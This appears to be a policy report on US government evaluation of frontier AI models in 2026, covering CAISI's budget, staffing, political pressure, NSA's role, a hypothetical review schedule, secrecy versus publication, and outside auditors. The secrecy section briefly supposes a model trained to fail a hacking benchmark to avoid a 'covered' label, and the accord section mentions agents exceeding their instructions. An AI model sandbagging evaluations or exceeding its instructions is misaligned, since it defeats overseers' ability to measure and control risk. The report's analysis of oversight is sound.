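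The main duties would apply to companies that have trained the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. They would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they are following it. Before each release, they would have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

These duties concern planning, disclosure and private audits. A new programme run by the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation would support government testing and let companies and laboratories evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate goes further and would require developers to take part in a government evaluation programme.

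Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September the House Science Committee had approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor. Their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains the safety rules, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

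Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which would partly close the gap for models used inside companies. Democrats won both chambers in November, so she may have a better chance in the new Congress, though she would have to reintroduce the bill.

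Lawmakers were also still negotiating the annual defence bill at the start of December. One prominent dispute was over chip exports, including a proposal to ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Such a ban could slow Chinese developers, but it wouldn't reveal what their existing models can do. The testing standards that the previous year's defence law set for spy agencies drew much less public attention, so the final text of this bill could also affect model testing.

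## Staff, money, computing and time

The agencies might not have enough people to test AI models if Congress made testing mandatory now. CAISI gets about $10 million a year for all its work. NSA and the Energy Department have much larger budgets, but neither publishes what it spends on testing AI models.

### What each body has

CAISI's money comes from a budget agreement that congressional leaders announced in January 2026. According to Federal Budget IQ, the agreement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI got the same amount in each of the two previous years. Its budget therefore stayed flat while it took on more developers and more capable models.

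NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives CAISI a slightly higher base of $11 million and counts its staff within an AI programme of 93 posts. It also budgets about $5.1 million in pay and benefits for 25 new full-time-equivalent staff, or roughly $203,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for roughly 50 people if CAISI bought no computing and hired no contractors. CAISI may also have staff on loan whose salaries come from another budget.

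Press accounts differ on how much larger the UK AI Security Institute is than CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's. Transformer reported that the institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If CAISI's budget is $10 million, the institute's would be about $60 million to $80 million a year by these ratios.

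A Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would give the Energy Department $54.2 billion, the most recent public figure, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

| Body | Public budget figure | What the figure includes | Staff who test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million, fiscal 2026 | All the centre's work | About 50 at most on that budget |
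| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $60–80 million a year, implied by press reports | The whole institute | Not separately reported; total staff more than three times CAISI's |
| NSA | None | The agency's budget is classified | Not public |
| Energy Department | $54.2 billion, Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | The whole department, from nuclear weapons to basic science | Not public |

The Energy Department's total budget is more than 5,000 times CAISI's, but that figure is almost useless for judging how much AI testing the department can do. A more useful figure would be the number of weapons scientists who could leave their normal work for two weeks when a new model arrives.

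### The increase requested for CAISI

Trump's budget for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the figure as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme. Both amounts exceed the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363, the House bill to make the centre permanent, would authorise.

CAISI's increase is the only one in NIST's request. NIST's total would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) attributes much of the drop to one-off projects Congress chose for 2026.

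The extra money would create 34 posts, including five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. None of the posts has a biology title, although under the request CAISI would test for chemical and biological threats. Two posts are for physical scientists, who could be chemists. In the same request, NIST would cut its biotechnology programme by 35% from its base level, so CAISI would probably still have to borrow biologists from other agencies.

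Pay and benefits would account for less than a third of the $16 million increase. Much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other services. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Those targets exclude unpublished tests, which seem to make up most of CAISI's work.

### Whether Congress has paid for the new work

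The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the June 2026 executive order relies on existing appropriations. This is awkward because congressional leaders settled the fiscal 2026 budget in January and the White House released its 2027 request in April, both before the order.

The 2027 budget request doesn't fit the order very well. It would cut about $707 million from CISA, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Two months after the request, Trump's order gave CISA new tasks. Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse it now leads. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reported that a Senate draft would keep Treasury's main cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million.

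As of early December 2026, Congress had not decided any agency's budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. A stopgap law was funding the government at largely 2026 levels until 11 December. By late November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Therefore, neither the proposed cut to CISA nor the increase for CAISI had taken effect.

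CAISI may wait much longer to start filling the 34 posts. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) reports that the White House budget office has asked for exceptions to a further stopgap that would last until 31 March. The exceptions it describes are for programmes such as submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon programme. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, also expected a stopgap into February or March. If he is right, about half the fiscal year could pass before CAISI can start hiring. Democrats will control both chambers by then and may want different amounts.

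### Hiring people who know models and threats

NIST budgeted a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279 for 31 of the 34 posts. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", after which they would presumably go back to industry.

Some people will take less money for this work. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But Transformer reported that the White House removed a CAISI director after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, to which the White House was hostile. Researchers considering a move from a company to the government therefore have to weigh the risk of being removed over a past employer as well as the pay cut.

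Short tours also fit badly with security clearances, because a background investigation can take months. If someone joins for two years and waits six months for a clearance, a quarter of the tour is over before they can work on a classified test. Agencies can reduce this loss by starting the investigation before the person's first day or by rehiring people who already have clearances. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, directs security agencies to help willing AI companies vet their staff, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). That could give each developer a few people who can receive secret findings.

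Hiring rules can also limit staffing. Federal agencies normally have to advertise a job and assess applicants through a formal process, while a company can make an offer within days. Congress can let an agency skip some of those steps for technical experts. H.R. 9363 limits how many such experts CAISI could hire, so it might eventually have the money for more staff but be unable to hire them.

People who understand both AI models and a particular threat are the hardest to find. In cyber, CAISI can recruit some of them directly, because many skilled hackers work for private security firms. It can't do that for nuclear weapons, so the realistic options are to teach some of the laboratories' weapons scientists how to test models or to have them work with someone who already knows how.

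### Programmes that were meant to help

Trump promised more staff and computing in his June directives, but little has appeared in public. The programmes may have made progress in secret, especially those in the intelligence agencies.

The Office of Personnel Management had until 1 August to expand hiring through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme that recruits technologists. As of early December, the office does not appear to have announced any hires for model testing. The order called for cybersecurity specialists, who would probably be more useful for repairing government networks than testing models.

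NSPM-11 also proposed a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on. Barbee-Garrett and colleagues noted that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve would be created, and wondered whether companies would come to see participation as a condition of winning government contracts. The reserve could help when several models arrive at once. But most people who know how to test a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, so someone would have to decide which models each expert could examine.

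The White House does not appear to have published the computing roadmap, which was due on 3 September, or to have announced a site for the AI test range. The roadmap was supposed to cover high-security computing facilities, which spy agencies badly need. The $9 billion the White House approved for chips should help, but the agencies also want those chips for intelligence work.

The Pentagon has asked for a much larger sum, $46 billion, for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wants the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to do this, Defense Daily reported. Even if Congress provided the money, evaluators would have to compete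 with other users for access to the machines.

### What a 30-day review might look like

The schedule below is a hypothetical example for the June order's 30-day access period. It assumes that by the first day, the agreements have been signed, the testers have their clearances and a large enough secure computer is free.

| Step | Days | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Secure transfer of the model | 1–3 | 3 days |
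| Setup, including checks that the model works as it does on the developer's servers | 4–6 | 3 days |
| Automated tests | 7–13 | 7 days |
| Expert testing | 14–21 | 8 days |
| Analysis | 22–24 | 3 days |
| Agreement between agencies | 25–27 | 3 days |
| Feedback to the developer | 28–30 | 3 days |

These are calendar days, so the experts would have to work through at least one weekend to get eight days. Both test periods are near the short end of the UK institute's range, and the schedule has no room for an uplift study. The developer would also have only three days to ask questions and start fixing anything serious before the trusted partners receive the model.

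If the transfer takes ten days because the receiving network needs a new security approval, the agencies must cut seven days from other work to still finish on day 30. They could cut expert testing from eight days to one, but they would then rely almost entirely on automated scores. Or they could keep the tests, skip the steps for reaching agreement between agencies and giving feedback, and cut a day of analysis. The developer might then get conflicting advice, or none before its partners have the model.

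The agencies could also ask the developer to wait until day 37. The developer might well agree if it had seen something worrying itself, but it could refuse.

Overlapping the steps would save time. Testers could run unclassified questions on the developer's servers while engineers move a copy of the model to the secure network. Experts could also begin on day 7, alongside the automated tests, but they would not yet have the early results that show them where to look.

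Now suppose two models arrive on the same day. The agencies can transfer and set up both together, but they have only one secure computer for automated tests and one team of experts. Other staff do the analysis. The first model follows the schedule. The second goes through automated tests on days 14–20, and the experts examine it on days 22–29, after they finish with the first. Its developer gets the last of the feedback on day 38, eight days late.

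A second computer wouldn't change that date. The second model's automated tests would finish a week earlier, but the experts wouldn't be free to review the model any sooner. A second expert team without a second computer would save only one day, because the second model's automated tests would still end on day 20. With both, the agencies could finish the two reviews on time. With only the second computer, they could still meet the deadline by giving the experts four days on each model, but the experts might miss problems that take longer to find.

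Overlapping reviews are quite likely. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 came out about a week apart.

### One team or several

A single testing body would make better use of a small staff. It could build its test software once, compare every model the same way and move people to the most urgent review. If CAISI and NSA split one expert team between them, each half would probably take longer to test a model, and neither could cover for an absent specialist.

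Threat experts are harder to gather in one place. A hacking specialist who leaves NSA soon loses touch with what foreign hackers are doing, and a weapons laboratory is unlikely to give up its best designers for work that may occupy them only a few weeks a year. If everyone worked in one body, a budget cut or political dispute could also stop all the testing at once.

Britain keeps its testers together in the AI Security Institute, which works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of NSA. The institute's leaders also have ties to the spy agencies and the prime minister's office. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

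Transformer thinks the institute has been better than CAISI at finding problems. The reports published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. But developers decide what goes into those reports, and CAISI may have told them about problems privately. CAISI has found flaws in OpenAI's products before.

The institute's results are only modest evidence for the British way of organising the work, because it has much more money and staff than CAISI. With six times its budget, CAISI might do nearly as well without changing its links to NSA. GCHQ's help, like NSA's, is largely limited to cyber.

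Still, the British division of labour seems sensible for the United States. CAISI could employ most of the testers, while NSA and the laboratories kept their threat experts and promised a fixed number of days from named specialists. Those specialists would need clearances and some practice with the test software before a model arrived. NSA and the laboratories would also need to release them from other work at short notice, because a 30-day review leaves little time to wait for them.

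## Publication, independence and outside checks

A larger staff would let the government test more models, but it wouldn't show outsiders that the results were right or protect the testers from political pressure. In 2026, officials changed who led CAISI, what it could publish and who its staff answered to. The administration describes these changes as coordination, while critics fear that CAISI is losing its independence.

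### What happened to CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April. The Trump administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to the company, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times reported only that the White House had asked Burns to resign and that some officials attributed this to its feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

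On 9 June, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. Its unnamed sources said White House officials had also made CAISI take down the May announcement of new testing agreements. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

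In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and publish "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Neither man appears to have replied publicly.

CAISI (2026) published again on 17 July, releasing its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days after finishing it. Its joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, and NIST updated it on 12 August. Both reports were about Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for those.

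Between the two reports, on about 20 July, Fall confirmed that he was resigning after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director as well. NDTV also noted that the list of participants in Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

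In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI still helped write the October guidance on AI agents, so the halt seems limited to findings about particular models.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its announced tasks include dealing with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, but not testing models.

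Eight days later, Reuters relayed the report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House under Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* doesn't name the office, so this could be the same arrangement or an additional one. Two news organisations with different kinds of sources described a similar change, so something probably did change, but nobody has published the terms of any new arrangement.

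The arrangement may already be out of date. On 19 November, officials announced that Cairncross was leaving. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that, according to a person familiar with the decision, Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job. Matishak's *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replaced him in an acting capacity. If the October plan survived his departure, CAISI's senior staff now answer partly to an official from NSA's parent department.

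### Coordination or political control

The administration says many agencies work on AI and someone has to coordinate them. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said in June that "the entire administration is working closely together", and a White House official later blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The administration's argument has some merit, since in June Commerce blocked two Anthropic models without an interagency review while other agencies were still designing the voluntary framework. Officials closer to the president might have prevented that. Some people also expect CAISI to get more attention and money if it is near the White House.

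Critics worry that officials will change CAISI's findings or withhold them to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks putting Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief in charge treats model safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. He worries that risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights would then get less attention.

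The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISI. It said instead that Trump had asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks.

No public evidence shows that anyone altered a CAISI result. There is much stronger evidence that the White House removed a director after four days and that officials restricted what CAISI could publish. These actions could affect results even if nobody gives an order, because a tester who has seen a director removed so quickly may hesitate to write an unwelcome conclusion.

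### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping a test secret goes roughly like this:

1. A good test of hacking ability reflects which attacks the government fears and which it can detect.
2. A foreign intelligence service that read the test would learn about both.
3. A developer that read the test could train its model on the questions, and the score would no longer be a reliable measure of the model's ability.
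4. The government can't show the test to the public without also showing it to foreign spies and developers.
5. The test should therefore stay secret.

Merve Hickok, who criticised the June order in Tech Policy Press, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If the benchmark were public, developers could also train their models on its hacking questions. A model trained this way might get a different score without becoming any more or less dangerous. It might even learn to fail the questions, if its developer wanted to avoid the "covered" label. The government does publish how it crash-tests cars, and manufacturers design their cars to do well, but a car built to pass a crash test is usually safer in a real crash.

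These premises justify hiding the questions, but hiding the results is justified only if the results themselves would help attackers. Sometimes they would. In July, for example, CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and would help write exploits. But a criminal could have learned much the same by downloading the model and trying it, while a hospital's security staff would be less likely to run their own tests. Secrecy makes more sense when attackers would struggle to discover the result themselves, for example if testers found that a model could fix a rare problem in growing a pathogen.

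### The argument for publication

The case for publishing has these steps:

1. Testers make mistakes that they don't notice.
2. Outsiders can find some of those mistakes if they can see the methods and results.
3. People who are choosing a model, or defending against one, need to know what it can do.
4. If an agency normally publishes its findings, outsiders can notice when a report is missing, which makes political pressure harder to hide.
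5. The government should therefore publish its findings unless publication would do more harm than good.

CAISI's reports illustrate the second premise by letting readers compare and check results. Its July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the Kimi K3 report six days later scored the same model at 24%. The difference is small and may come from different settings, but only someone with both reports would know to ask about it. Readers can also judge how reliable a result is. NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. From that alone, a statistician can calculate that its long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

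A score alone isn't always enough to find a mistake. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether it booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Outsiders would need a record of the agent's steps to catch that kind of mistake, but the record could reveal more of the test than a score would.

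Budd's letter mostly supports the third premise. He argued that CAISI's published work on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that publishing findings helps other researchers.

The events of 2026 at least partly support the fourth premise. CAISI used to publish, so reporters and members of Congress noticed when it stopped. Nobody could notice a missing NSA report, because NSA has never published an evaluation of a named model. But the attention to CAISI's halt doesn't seem to have ended it. Partial publication can also mislead. If officials released only reports on Chinese models, the public would get a one-sided picture even if every report were accurate.

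### What officials could publish without the test

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because much of what outsiders want to know isn't in the questions.

| Information | Could officials publish it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can object | Yes | Very little |
| How many models NSA has tested and how many it has designated | Yes | Outsiders might guess which models, if there are few |
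| Scores on unclassified tests, with error margins and the number of attempts | Yes, as in the Kimi K3 report | Attackers could use them to choose a model |
| A short conclusion from a classified test | Often, after a security review | It could point attackers to a weakness |
| The exact threshold for a covered model | Probably not | A developer could aim just below it |
| Classified questions, the model's answers and the intelligence behind them | No | They would reveal what the government knows |

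Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency) and offers no way to get results through freedom of information requests. The order does lack all three, but it leaves the audit agency's existing powers and the Freedom of Information Act in place. That act lets agencies withhold properly classified material, so a request would probably produce little. A yearly summary with the information in the first two rows would address much of her complaint without revealing any test questions.

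The order lets agencies share assessments with researchers as well as developers, according to the Federal Register. A university team with the right clearances could therefore see results that the public can't.

### Whether NSA's director sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. The order leaves "such a determination" to the director, and the objection depends on what that phrase means. Read literally, it means determining the threshold, because that is the only determination the order's previous sentence assigns to the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security Departments.

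The order seems to have the three departments set the threshold together and NSA's director then decide which models exceed it. The law firm Wiley reads it this way in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, and so does IAPS. The order gives the departments and the director different lists of officials to consult. If both lists were for setting the threshold, there would be two sets of instructions for the same decision.

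On this reading, the criticism is overstated but partly valid. Treasury and Homeland Security could object to a threshold they thought was wrong, though the order sets no procedure for resolving a disagreement among the three. After consulting others, the director alone then decides on each model, using a standard that NSA helped write. The order provides no appeal, although the president or the defence secretary could presumably tell the director to reconsider.

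The order makes the three departments responsible for developing the benchmark and deciding when to share assessments with developers. Some accounts overstate the director's power. Breaking Defense (2026) described the benchmark as NSA's to develop, and Budd wrote that the director decides when to share assessments.

### Who could check the evaluators

Four kinds of outside check are available or under discussion. They differ in who pays, who could see classified tests and who makes the final decision.

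| Check | Who pays | Who has clearance | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department | The centres' cleared staff | Government agencies can overrule the centre |
| Independent evaluation clearinghouse | AI companies that opt in | Private auditors would need to get it | The clearinghouse chooses the auditor but can't change a government finding |
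| Inspectors general and congressional committees | Taxpayers | Investigators, members of Congress and some of their aides | Neither can reverse a decision on a model, but Congress can change the law or the budget |
| Auditors under the White House accord | AI companies, presumably | The reported terms don't require it | The company can ignore or replace the auditor |

#### Federally funded research centres

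The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint some federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a category that includes the contractor-run national laboratories, as outside assessors. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, much as officials now decide whether to authorise a cloud service after outside assessors examine its security.

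Using an FFRDC is probably the most practical way to check a classified benchmark, but the assessors would be independent only of developers, not of the government. An FFRDC that embarrassed NSA would be criticising part of the department that funds it. Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, so if NSA's secret benchmark resembles that one, another centre should do the check.

An assessor also needs to review enough decisions to find mistakes. Suppose NSA judges one model in ten wrongly. An assessor who rechecked ten randomly chosen decisions would have about a 35% chance of finding no mistakes, compared with about 4% for 30 decisions. Few frontier models come out each year, so the assessor might have to recheck every decision. Doing this before each release would use up part of the 30-day access period. A later recheck would be too late for that model but could improve the next decision.

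The public would learn little if the assessor's reports were also secret. The centre could at least publish how many decisions it had reviewed and how often it disagreed.

#### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private AI auditors and assign them to companies. Participating companies would pay fees to support the system. Today a developer can choose its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. Under the proposal, an auditor could write a harsh report without losing its next job, because the clearinghouse would assign the work.

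The proposal relies on private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* reduced the weight courts give to agencies' interpretations of the law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the proposal, such rulings will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. If so, a law making CAISI permanent might not stop a president from removing its director. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the president might be able to pressure its leaders too.

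The fee is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. The clearinghouse would check companies' claims, not the work of CAISI or NSA. It would help the government's testers mainly by giving the public a second opinion to compare with theirs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-led body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body might attract more companies, but the industry would have more influence over it.

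#### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could compare drafts, read emails and interview staff to find out whether anyone had changed a CAISI report. The findings could be public even if the test stayed secret. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers CAISI, and NSA has its own. Inspectors general can recommend changes but can't impose them, and they aren't safe from political pressure. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

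Congressional committees have more power, because they can demand documents and testimony and influence budgets. Agencies can easily ignore a letter from one senator, like Budd's, but not a subpoena. Democrats will run the committees from January 2027 and have already complained about the administration's explanations for recent technology outages. However, the science and commerce committees oversee NIST, while the intelligence and armed services committees oversee NSA. Unless they cooperate, one group could hear only why CAISI thought a model was safe, and the other only why NSA didn't.

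#### The accord's auditors

Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to hire external auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing", and by 8 November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

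The auditors could find serious problems, especially with agents that exceed their instructions. But the Associated Press noted that companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. An audit of whether a system works as intended also omits much of what government testers look for. For example, a model designed to be an excellent programmer might pass the audit even though that skill also lets it write excellent exploits.

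Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies have their own evaluators. The accord's reported terms don't require auditors to have security clearances, so they probably couldn't compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about hackers or weapons programmes. Government testers can make that comparison, and they don't work for the developer.
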